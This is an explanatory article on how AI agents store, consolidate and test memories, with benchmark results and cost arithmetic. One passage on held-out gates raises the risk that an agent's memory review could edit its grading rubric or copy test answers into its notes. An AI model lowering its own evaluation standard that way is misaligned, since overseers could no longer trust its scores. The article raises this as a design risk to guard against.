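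Other experiments suggest that memories are harder to reuse on a different task than with a different model. Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ViLoMem*, tested both on questions about images. On a set of college-level questions, a small model scored 65.5 without memory and 69.9 with its own memories. It scored 71.3 with memories that two larger models had written for the same questions, but 65.1 with memories from other sets of questions. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) likewise found that memories transferred more reliably between models than between datasets.

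Moving memories between models can still make them less useful. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents benefited from memories written by both stronger and weaker models, but benefited most from their own. *MemCollab* (2026) found that copying memories directly can make the receiving model worse, because they mix useful knowledge with habits of the model that wrote them. To address this, it has different models attempt the same task and builds the memory by comparing their runs. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) instead trains an interface that adapts memories to each model, and the interface also worked with six models not used in training.

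Models also differ in how much they gain from memory. Megagon Labs' *Memory-Augmented Learning for LLM Agents Without Fine-Tuning* reports a moderate correlation, 0.40, between how readily a model accepts outside reasoning and how much it gains from stored critiques. The same readiness makes a model more likely to accept a bad note, and in a shared store a bad note reaches every copy as fast as a good one. In their banking experiment, Tablan and colleagues therefore let each agent save a lesson only after the task had ended and the agent had the result.

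## Reviewing memory between tasks and deciding which changes to keep

Waiting for the result before saving a lesson, as the banking agents did, keeps an agent from recording a failed method as a good one. The agent still has to guess what later tasks will need. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, calls every note a prediction that something will matter later. After a question about May's revenue, for example, the sales agent could note that refunds have positive amounts, that the query took forty seconds, or that the manager wanted a chart. It hasn't seen June's questions yet, so it can't be sure which of these will be useful.

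An agent can also save a mistake as if it were a fact. For example, it might blame a low total for France on a late data export when its own query had left out a country code. If it saves that explanation, the note will look as reliable as the one about cents, and the agent will have no reason to doubt it in the next session.

*Consolidation* is the review and reorganisation of memory between tasks, when an agent can compare many finished runs and see how each one ended. Anthropic calls it *dreaming* and added it to its hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026).

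### What agents save when they have to guess

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares how different Claude models handle this guesswork. In one experiment, a model queried a database to answer a series of questions, learned the correct answer after each one, and could then write notes for later. Each question started a new session, so nothing carried over except the memory folder. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes these notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about its errors. Opus 4.7 kept one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model whose notes mostly contained a rule, the evidence for it and a warning about known traps.

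Sonnet 4.6, the weakest note-taker, nearly doubled its score when a prompt told it to read its notes first and then test its explanations. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 were better note-takers, but they lost most of the benefit of memory when told to record only failures, probably because their notes then left out methods that had worked.

The researchers also had Claude models play the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which badges mark progress, with a folder for notes. Two of them looked like this after about 10,000 steps:

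| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory files | 413 | 9, plus an overview file |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

The older model wrote a file for every battle, item and character it met. The game state kept changing, so these records went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its time on its notes. It started its fourth "main" folder near step 10,000. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

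Fable 5 saved plans, routes and rules about how the game works, but not its money or position, which the screen shows on every turn. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses, caught one immediately, and saved the new timing as a rule. A single catch could have been luck, so even a model that takes good notes may save a coincidence as a rule.

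Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game. These runs don't isolate the effect of the notes, though, because the newer models are better at nearly everything. A cleaner test would be to give Fable 5 the older model's 413 files and see how far it got.

### From transcripts to the lines that every session loads

Anthropic divides memory into four layers, which 박정환 (2026) describes for Korean readers in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*. The last column shows how the layers apply to the sales agent.

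| Layer | What it holds | In the sales agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | The unedited record of requests, actions and results | Every query, error and complaint |
| Memory notes | What an agent chose to save | "Refunds have positive amounts" |
| Memory representations | Pages that arrange knowledge by topic and link it | A page on payments that covers refunds and cents |
| Injected context | Short text that the harness loads at the start of every session | "Check totals against the ledger", and a list of pages |

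A weekly review for the sales agent could go through these steps:

1. Compare each note with the transcripts behind it. Thursday's transcript shows that the French export arrived on time, so the review replaces the note about the export with one about the country code.
2. Merge duplicates. Three sessions each recorded the problem with test accounts, and one note is enough. The exception for sales before refunds has to survive this step.
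3. Look for patterns across sessions. If eleven sessions lost time on the same renamed column, none of them could tell that the problem was common.
4. Write or extend the topic pages and link them to the notes.
5. Choose the few lines that every session will load, and move the rest down a layer.

The third step needs information that no single session has. Anthropic's talk *Memory and dreaming for self learning agents* says the company built the feature partly because each agent saw only its own part of the work and many agents made the same mistakes. 杨亮 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, adds that a review can fill gaps in knowledge that several sessions left open. Anthropic's review reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature*. It then builds a new store and leaves the old one intact, so a developer can go back to it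 if the review made the memory worse.

The last step matters because an error in the injected context reaches every session. Length is a problem too. According to 机器之心, the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, warns that the model follows long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which is an index to the rest. A short selection can still leave out what the task needs if the harness chooses it before seeing the task. Lorica describes an agent framework that had a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six entries this way. The right rule reached the context on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

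### One wrong note and its correction

In *Pokémon Red*, the road to Cerulean City leads through Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance, a one-way ledge drops players back onto the road they came by. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, as its landmark. At some point it wrote down that the Center was east of the mountain, when it is to the west. So when Claude left the Center, it recorded Mt. Moon as finished, walked on and fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, and Claude concluded that it had gone too far west.

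With this note in memory, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times, then retreated to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City in that run. The researchers also ran a review on the folder containing the wrong note. Claude compared the note with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote it. Starting from the corrected folder, Claude walked back to Mt. Moon and got through to the city.

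This is one case, but it shows how much harm a single false note can do. The correction was possible because the transcripts contained the building's true position. If the sales agent reports a wrong revenue figure and nobody objects, its transcript contains only a query and a plausible number, so a review has nothing to check them against. Consolidation can find notes that contradict the transcripts, but it would have to go back to the ledger to find an error that the transcripts share.

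Some reviews also turn up little worth saving. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026), whose company had built a product around stored transcripts, reports that letting agents search their past sessions didn't help on software tasks when they already had other sources of context. Automatic reviews of transcripts didn't help much either, unless a person took part. A code repository already holds the results of earlier work, so the transcripts may add mostly abandoned attempts. Pokémon notes that repeated what was on the screen also added little.

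### Working on the material before the question arrives

The idea of using the time between requests comes from Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, a study by researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley. A model usually gets its background material and the question together. In their method, it gets the material first, guesses what people might ask, and rewrites the material with useful inferences already worked out:

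```
between requests:       c' = S(c)          c = the original material
for each question q:    answer = T(q, c')  with a small budget of tokens
```

To test this, they split mathematics problems into a description and a question. With prepared descriptions, models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens at answer time. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on school-level word problems and 18 percent on competition problems. The gains were largest when the question was easy to predict from the description. On the word problems, models with plenty of tokens for their answers did slightly better without preparation, possibly because the prepared text included irrelevant inferences. Five parallel rounds of preparation generally worked better than ten.

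Preparation pays only if enough questions share it. Lin and colleagues assumed that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting, because fast responses need more expensive computing. With N questions about the same material, the cost is then

```
cost per question = (preparation tokens) / N + 10 × (answer tokens)
```

In a made-up example, 20,000 tokens of preparation shorten each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. Each preparation token counts as 1 unit and each answer token as 10. Without preparation, each question uses 10,000 units. With it, the average per question is 22,000 units if only one question is asked, about 8,700 if three share the preparation, and 4,000 if ten do. In the experiments, asking ten questions per description lowered the average per question by a factor of up to 2.5.

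Sleep-time compute draws inferences from material the model already has. Consolidation also uses the results of an agent's actions, so it can discard a conclusion that failed. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) uses "sleep" to mean something else, a phase in which a language model itself integrates new facts while limiting catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new learning.

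### A wiki built from 350,000 files

Anthropic's largest test of consolidation used about 350,000 internal files, totaling 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. Each session continued from the last, and the agents coordinated through a shared log. The researchers then asked 25 questions and measured what share of the grading criteria the answers met.

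| What the agent could use | Criteria met, in percent |
| --- | --- |
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13 |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48 |
| Search | 53 |
| Search and wiki | 61 |

The wiki on its own was worse than ordinary search, even after 128 sessions. It helped most as a guide to what the agent should search for. An 8-point advantage on only 25 questions is suggestive but not firm evidence.

The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. But building and maintaining a wiki also takes computation, as 박정환 points out. If each of the 128 sessions had used a million tokens, the savings would have matched that total only after about 6,400 questions. A wiki of this size is therefore easier to justify by better answers than by token savings.

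In tests on legal documents, the benefit of a wiki depended on the type of question. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required several documents, the agent scored 87 percent with a wiki and 73 percent with search alone. The wiki did not clearly help on another task, where each graded point usually appeared in a single file. In a third task, the agents turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, which was almost twice as long as its sources and so did not condense them.

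### Forgetting and deleting

A review that only adds and links entries will fill the store with outdated facts. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent had learned them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent without any memory scored 0.31. An agent designed to replace old entries with newer ones also scored 0.21. One possible reason is that the program replaces an old entry only if it recognises that the new one concerns the same thing, and it could miss that connection between the notes about cents and the move to euros.

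Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found far more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on giving it up. It is often better to retire an outdated note than to erase it. If the move to euros happened on 1 July, the review could limit the cents note to payments before that date. The agent would then ignore the note for August payments but still find it when someone asks about last year's archive.

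Sometimes information must be permanently deleted, for example when a customer asks the company to erase their data. The four layers make this harder because a customer's name may be in a transcript, a note, a topic page and the injected index, as well as in the old store that the harness keeps in case a review goes wrong. If the company deletes only the note, the next review may reread the transcript and write the note again. Each note and page needs a record of its sources so that the company can find and delete every copy. The harness also has to discard old versions after a set date, which limits how far back a developer can undo a bad review.

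### Testing a change before keeping it

The instructions for a review can be wrong. In another of Anthropic's legal tests, a simulated acquisition, several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table in a wiki and overwrote each other's entries. The briefing that Claude wrote from this wiki covered 41 of 57 graded facts. The researchers had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word, and coverage rose. Claude had improved the update procedure u as well as the memory it produces. But the gain came on the same task that Claude had studied to revise the instructions, so it is weak evidence that they would help with another acquisition.

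A *held-out gate* addresses this problem by keeping a change to context or memory only if it does no harm on tasks set aside for testing. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, built a method called RSEA around such a gate. The agent carries a short strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures. In each round, it attempts some practice tasks, and the same fixed model then rewrites all three texts:

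```
current = best = empty text
best_score = score(empty text, held-out tasks)

repeat for each round:
    runs      = attempt the practice tasks with current
    candidate = model(current + runs + "rewrite the three texts")
    s         = score(candidate, held-out tasks)
    if s >= score(current, held-out tasks):  current = candidate
    if s >  best_score:                      best, best_score = candidate, s

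return best
```

A candidate that ties with the current version can become the starting point for the next round, which lets the search move on when progress stalls. To become the final version, a candidate has to beat every earlier score, including that of an agent with no added text. If none does, RSEA returns empty text and the agent works as it did before.

The researchers compared RSEA with six other methods in the same harness, using a Qwen model with 7 billion weights for ALFWorld and one with 30 billion for the other benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop. ReAct is the plain agent, which alternates reasoning and actions without any learned text. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) collects procedures from successful runs. The table leaves out Reflexion because it retries each task and so had more attempts.

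| Method | Test before keeping a change | ALFWorld, percent | τ-bench, percent | WebShop, 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | | 64.6 | 41.7 | 0.43 |
| GEPA | Yes, on small batches | 63.9 | 41.7 | 0.42 |
| AWM | No | 65.4 | 51.7 | 0.46 |
| ACE | Yes, ties allowed | 66.9 | 40.0 | 0.45 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 70.7 | 36.7 | 0.14 |
| RSEA | Yes, strict | 69.3 | 40.0 | 0.44 |

No method scored highest on every benchmark. Dynamic Cheatsheet had the highest score on ALFWorld but scored two thirds lower than the plain agent on WebShop. RSEA was significantly better than the plain agent on ALFWorld and not significantly worse on any benchmark. On WebShop, every candidate change lowered the held-out score, so the gate rejected them all and RSEA ran without added text. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, RSEA answered 4 of 30 correctly and the plain agent answered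 5, but which of the two scored higher varied between repeated evaluations.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reliability depends more on the gate than on what the agent writes. Their results support this only in part. AWM has no gate, yet it outscored the plain agent on all three benchmarks in the table. The gate is also not the only difference between Dynamic Cheatsheet and RSEA, since Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its sheet after every task. In a more direct test on ALFWorld, the researchers removed RSEA's gate and selected versions by their scores on the practice tasks. The chosen version scored 100 percent on those tasks but 66.7 percent on the test tasks, compared with 67.3 percent with the gate and 63.6 percent for the plain agent. The gate barely changed the test score, but it did prevent a large overestimate, because a developer who relied on the practice score would have expected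 a perfect agent.

### What a gate costs and what it misses

Each round of RSEA uses one call to rewrite the text, but the agent must also attempt all the held-out tasks with the new version. On τ-bench, rewriting and selection took 190 calls in total. Suppose the sales agent answers 100 questions a day and tests one new version of its memory each night on 30 held-out questions. The gate then adds 30 percent to the number of runs, and someone has to supply 30 correct answers. Testing 20 new notes one at a time would take 600 runs, so a harness will usually test the night's changes together. One bad note can then cause the gate to reject several good ones.

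A small test set also lets harmful changes through. If a bad edit lowers an agent's accuracy from 60 to 50 percent, and each version answers 20 separate questions, the worse version still scores higher about one time in five. With 200 questions each, this happens about 2 percent of the time. Trying many candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck. That may have happened with RSEA on τ-bench, where the held-out score rose from 20 to 36 percent, but the final version solved one fewer of the 60 test tasks than the plain agent. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the noise, and so does retesting a winner on new ones.

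The strict rule can reject correct notes about rare facts. If none of the 30 questions involves the supplier with two names, a note about that supplier can't raise the score, so the gate will discard it. Allowing ties would keep the note, but it would also admit text that merely happens to do no harm on those 30 questions, which is why Nguyen and colleagues prefer the strict rule. The strict rule suits general instructions, which affect nearly every task and can do damage anywhere. For a single fact, the harness can check whether it is true and use the gate only to confirm that it does no harm.

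Many tasks have no single correct answer to compare with. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's service lets developers write a rubric of success criteria, which a separate model uses to grade the agent's output. A gate could use these grades as its scores. In one example from Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a writing agent grades drafts against editorial principles that it retrieves from memory. If a review can edit those principles, it can also lower the standard its work has to meet at the gate. The gate's rubric should therefore be outside the memory that the agent can change. The held-out tasks and the transcripts of the test runs should also be outside it, or the next review may copy the answers into its notes.

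### When tasks never repeat

A gate is reliable only if the held-out tasks resemble future ones. An agent that investigates a different accounting anomaly every month has no such tasks, and its score on last month's anomaly does little to predict its score on the next. Held-out tasks can also become outdated in ordinary work. After the move to euros, an old test with an answer in cents would cause the gate to reject the corrected note.

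The harness can still check whether a note is true by comparing it with the transcript or, better, with the database itself, but it can't check in advance whether the note will be useful. It therefore makes sense to add unproven notes to the searchable store, where they affect only the tasks that retrieve them, and to require a person's approval for anything that every session will load. If the agent later does worse and someone notices, the developer can restore the old store.

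## Measuring whether an agent has learned from experience

An agent's success rate alone is a poor guide to whether it has learned from experience. As Lorica points out, an agent can solve 95 percent of its tasks without getting any better at them. A strong model might have solved just as many on its first day. Even a rising success rate doesn't prove learning, because the later tasks may have been easier than the earlier ones.

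The standard control is the same agent, with the same model and tools, run on the same tasks but with its memory wiped between them. If the agent that keeps its memory does better, the likely reason is something it carried over from earlier tasks.

### Gain, slope and transfer

*Memory gain* is an agent's score with its memory minus its score when its memory is wiped between tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) calculates the gain for each task, and also divides the average gain by the agent's *headroom*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score without memory.

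```
gain(t)         = score with memory(t) - score with memory wiped(t)
memory gain     = average of gain(t) over all tasks
headroom closed = memory gain / (maximum score - average score with memory wiped)
```

A hard task lowers both scores in the first line, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. Memory gain can be negative. In the test of changing facts, which *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) also cites, it was −0.10 for the agent that only added to its memory.

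A *learning curve* plots the score over successive tasks, and its slope is the average improvement per task. Take these invented scores for the sales agent:

| | Questions 1–10 | Questions 31–40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With memory | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Memory wiped | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Gain | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The score with memory rises by 0.30 over 30 questions, or 0.01 per question. Half of that rise also appears without memory, so the later questions were easier, and the gain from memory grows by only 0.005 per question. A slope can also miss fast learning, because an agent that learns everything useful from its first question has a curve that jumps once and then stays flat. Looking at the whole curve helps to catch this.

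*Transfer* is the gain on kinds of task that the agent hasn't met before. To measure it, a developer freezes the agent's memory after a period of practice, then compares its performance on new kinds of task with that of a copy whose memory has been wiped. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents that control a body complete two basic tasks before attempting a harder one that combines them, while a control group attempts the harder task without practice. A memory can be useful without transferring, as when a note about refunds helps with every question about refunds but none about stock levels. A company that hopes its agent is becoming a better analyst in general therefore needs the transfer score.

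### Other reasons for a difference

An agent with memory usually does more computing than its control. It reads its notes and may call the model again after each task to write new ones. Part of its advantage could come from this extra computing, so the control should get the same instructions and the same budget of tokens and calls. Memory can also make an agent work less. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post, describes an agent that called its code tool 2.7 times per puzzle with memory and 15.4 times without, but had no measurable savings overall. Reporting how much computing each agent used alongside its score makes such differences visible.

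An agent can also score well on a test by saving the answer to a question and repeating it when the question comes back. This is useful at a help desk, but it doesn't show that the agent could answer a different question. In Anthropic's database experiment, according to 机器之心, Claude Opus 5's notes contained answers to earlier questions as well as general rules. A better test uses the same kind of task with new details. If the agent learned to subtract refunds from a question about April, the test should ask about June.

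If the control gets the same tasks in the same order, a run of easy questions at the end helps both versions equally. But the order also affects what an agent can learn. An early question may reveal that amounts are in cents, or an early misunderstanding may spoil the next twenty answers. Averaging results over several orders reduces this effect. Asawa and colleagues shuffle tasks only within each phase of a test, so that a planned change such as a database migration still happens at the intended point.

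Feedback during a test can reveal the solution. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 combinations of harness and model on 600 levels of professional work. An agent that failed a level received a diagnosis and could submit once more. A better second submission may only show that the agent followed the diagnosis, so evidence of learning has to come from the next task. The feedback should also be no more detailed than what the agent will get in deployment. If users only tell a sales agent that a figure is wrong, a test that supplies the right figure will overestimate how much the agent will learn from them.

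Finally, two runs of the same agent differ by chance. Suppose the gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over 40 questions, the standard error of the average is 0.4/√40 ≈ 0.06, so a 95 percent interval extends about 0.12 in each direction, and a measured gain of 0.05 could easily be luck. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the questions as independent, when a single false note in memory can affect the answers to all later questions. Developers should repeat the whole sequence several times, starting from an empty memory each time, and repeat the control as often.

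### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench) from six tasks in which the agent has to discover something it can't know from training.

| Task | Length | What the agent can discover | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Table layout and units | Queries saved |
| Bug fixes | 19 issues | How two code repositories work | Steps saved |
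| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, even when silent | Overlap with the true channels |
| Disease studies | 20 reports | What affects survival across five studies | Improvement on a simple average |
| Poker | 120 hands | Opponents' fixed strategies | Profit per hand |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates and effects of price | Accuracy |

The agent generally sees its score after each answer, but not in the disease studies, where it can learn only by comparing one study with another.

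The database task closely resembles the running example. The agent doesn't get a description of the tables, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question:

```
score = 1 - queries used / 15     if the answer is correct
score = 0                         if it is wrong
```

A correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. After question 20, a simulated migration adds a new price column for electronics but leaves the old one in place, and it splits some dates into year and month. An agent that keeps relying on its old notes will write wrong queries.

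The June 2026 results include systems that keep the entire history in context, with no separate memory. *Notepad* systems have the model update a page of notes at each turn. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant.

| System and model | Headroom closed, percent | Cost of a full run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
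| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Even the best system closed only a quarter of its headroom. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This held in most of their comparisons, but Mem0 tied with the full history on GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad (9.4 percent) than with its full history (6.2 percent). These sequences are also short enough for the history to stay in the context, which can hold 40 questions but not a year of them.

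The intervals are somewhat too narrow. The researchers ran most systems five times but each control only once, so the intervals leave out how much the control's results vary between runs.

The gain from experience can also be split into two parts. The first is the gain on the first task after each change of phase, when an agent can rely only on older knowledge. The second is the gain on the tasks that follow, when it has fresh feedback. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, gained almost nothing on those first tasks, so what they had learned applied mostly to the phase in which they learned it.

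A gain near zero can mean that the agent found nothing useful to remember, not that its memory is bad. In the disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 scored close to zero both with and without its history. Experts had confirmed that the underlying pattern was learnable, but no system found it.

### Claude's scores with and without memory

Anthropic used this CL-Bench task in the database experiment that compared its models' notes. 박정환 gives the average scores, out of 1, with and without the memory folder. The last two columns are calculated from these scores.

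| Model | Without memory | With memory | Memory gain | Headroom closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |

Opus 5.5 scored 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it. This gain of 0.183 is 53 percent of the 0.345 it could have gained before reaching the maximum of 1. If every answer had been correct, these scores would correspond to 5.2 queries per question without memory and 2.4 with it.

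A perfect score is probably out of reach, because it would require answering every question without any queries. An agent can use notes about the tables to decide where to look, but it usually still has to run a query. With one query per question, the highest possible score is 14/15, or 0.93. Measured against that limit, Opus 5.5 achieved 66 percent of its possible improvement and Opus 5 about 69 percent. The real limit must be lower, because the first questions and the migration also require some exploration.

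Opus 5.5 gained less from memory than Opus 5, both in raw points and as a share of headroom, so there is no evidence here that the newest models gain more. Opus 5.5 started higher, and all three models finished within about 0.02 of each other. They may have reached nearly the best score that notes allow on this task, in which case it can no longer distinguish between them. A harder database would help to compare them, and so would swapping their note folders. If Opus 5 did just as well with Opus 5.5's notes as with its own, the newer model's notes would be no more useful.

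Older models did differ in how they used memory. A general hint that a memory folder existed was enough for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to improve markedly. Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering nine times out of ten, but Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time, so its notes could help it little. Lorica gives scores of 0.364 without explicit instructions and 0.641 with them for an unnamed older model, almost certainly Sonnet 4.6. The agent had its memory folder both times, so the increase of 0.277 measures the effect of adding instructions, not of adding memory. Even with memory and good instructions, the older model scored slightly below Opus 5.5 without memory.

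There seems to have been one large improvement, when models began to read and test their notes without prompting, and no clear increase in memory gain since. Three models on one task are weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

### Continual-ARC

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests more strictly whether an agent has learned a rule or only stored answers. It uses ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The agent sees each of 25 rules eight times, with long gaps in between and a new grid every time, so a stored answer is never correct.

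The agent is told only whether its answer is correct. Each wrong answer adds one penalty point, and so does each *demonstration*, an extra example of the rule at work. The agent can use up to eight of each per puzzle, and an unsolved puzzle adds 16 points. The control is again the same agent with its memory wiped.

Lenton and colleagues calculate an agent's share learned, which is the fraction of avoidable spending it avoided. Suppose the agent with its memory wiped spends 4 points on each of a rule's eight appearances, 32 in total. An agent with perfect memory would spend 4 points the first time and nothing afterwards, so memory could save at most 28. If a real agent spends 4 points the first time and 2 each time after that, its total is 18. That saves 14 of the 28 points, so its share learned is 0.5.

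After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent and test it on two sets of 100 puzzles. One set has new grids for the 25 familiar rules, and the other has 100 unfamiliar rules. The table shows the share of the wiped agent's spending that each method saved. Both models ran in a harness called prime-agent, except in the two baseline rows.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, familiar rules | Qwen3.5-9B, new rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, familiar rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, new rules |
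| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Baseline: replay old demonstrations | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Baseline: save a tested program per rule | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Training the weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | | |

The first baseline learns no rules. It stores the demonstrations it has paid for and shows them to the model again for free, and it beat both agents that kept their own notes. Without such a baseline, GLM's saving of 0.25 would have looked like a modest success. That figure comes from three runs, and the paper's main table gives only 0.12, with an interval that includes zero.

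GLM's score understates the quality of its notes. The Prime-agent framework picked its six entries before seeing the task, so GLM's rules reached the context on only 40 of the 154 occasions when they were available. Bad notes could have produced the same score, so the researchers had to read the stored files and check what the harness had loaded.

Three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna also produced no measurable savings with their default settings, each for a different reason. In prime-agent, the model never marked a note for use in later sessions. Hermes-agent loaded its notes nearly every time, but they contained general advice. Openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory. Lenton's employer also builds agent systems, but not these three.

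With expert guidance, the same harnesses saved between 62 and 72 percent on familiar rules. The guidance was for the model to write a program for each rule, test it on the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. The harnesses and the model could therefore remember, but a person had to supply the strategy.

*Told what to keep, they keep it* reports that hermes-agent solved 52 percent of the 46 returns where it loaded notes that named the puzzle, compared with 81 percent of the other 129. The gap is worrying, but it doesn't show that the notes did harm, because an agent probably writes more about puzzles it finds difficult and would have solved fewer of those anyway. Finding out whether the notes did harm would require withholding them at random.

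No note-based method clearly helped with new rules, even though all the familiar rules come from a single library of 160 basic operations. Training the weights did help: Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles, up from 18, after a procedure called DAgger trained it to imitate GLM's replies in situations that Qwen itself had reached. Part of that gain came from learning to operate the harness, since untrained Qwen solved 31 without the harness and 22 to 33 in it with expert guidance.

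Most of these runs used small models on the easiest of three ARC levels, so stronger models may do better. Every puzzle also comes with a label that identifies its rule. In this respect the benchmark is easier than real work like the sales agent's, where questions aren't labeled by the lesson they require.

### Months of real use

At 100 questions a day, the sales agent would finish CL-Bench's database task in less than half a day and Continual-ARC's puzzles in two days. Neither test shows what happens after a memory store has grown to tens of thousands of notes, the tables have changed six times, or small errors have accumulated for a year. In real work, users also rarely say whether an answer was right. Over a few months, they may learn to phrase questions in ways the agent handles well, which would raise its score even if its memory contributed nothing. Lenton and colleagues also tested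 agents that learn from several users at once, but they did not measure whether one user's private information reached another.

A company can measure how much memory helps a deployed agent by sending a random tenth of questions to a copy with an empty memory. Changes in the users, the database or the model then affect both versions alike. Lorica suggests tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. The company could add a third version with its memory frozen after the first month, which would show whether the later notes helped.

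Such a trial can take months to give a clear result. Suppose the agent answers 70 percent of questions correctly without memory and 75 percent with it. A month of 20 working days provides 200 control questions, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so the 5-point gain could still be chance. After six months, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, which is small enough to make the gain clear.

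## What better context can and cannot add to a fixed model

Even a clear result from such a trial would show only that memory had helped so far. The sales agent might improve from 70 to 75 percent in six months and then stay at 75, because the weights it uses to write and read its notes never change. Whether it levels off like this depends largely on what the notes have to supply.

Missing facts are the easiest thing for context to add. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a frozen coding assistant, trained in January, that doesn't know about libraries released in March. But an agent can read a new library's documentation, just as the sales agent reads its note about cents.

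Memory can also hold procedures. Once the sales agent has a tested query for monthly revenue, it doesn't have to work one out again, so it answers faster and makes fewer mistakes. It could sometimes solve the problem without the stored query.

Greater reasoning ability would mean solving problems that the model now fails even with every relevant fact in its context and plenty of time. Suppose two ledgers disagree because of a chain of twelve adjustments, each depending on the last. If the model loses track at the fifth, another fact about refunds won't help, but a note on method might. A child who knows the times tables up to ten can multiply two seven-digit numbers by following the rules of long multiplication. Procedures can therefore partly substitute for ability, though how far is disputed.

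### A fixed model can run any program

Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that an existing language model with fixed weights can, in principle, run any computer program if it can read from and write to an external memory.

Without external memory, a model with a limited context window and no randomness has only finitely many possible inputs, so it amounts to an enormous lookup table. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to a dictionary, which stores a value under each name. One entry, called op, holds the next prompt.

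```
while memory["op"] is not "halt":
    prompt = memory["op"], with stored values filled in
    output = model(prompt)
    store every assignment in the output, such as  x = "1",  in memory
```

The model acts as the processor and the dictionary as the working memory. Filling in values and finding assignments takes only simple pattern matching, which cannot run arbitrary programs by itself.

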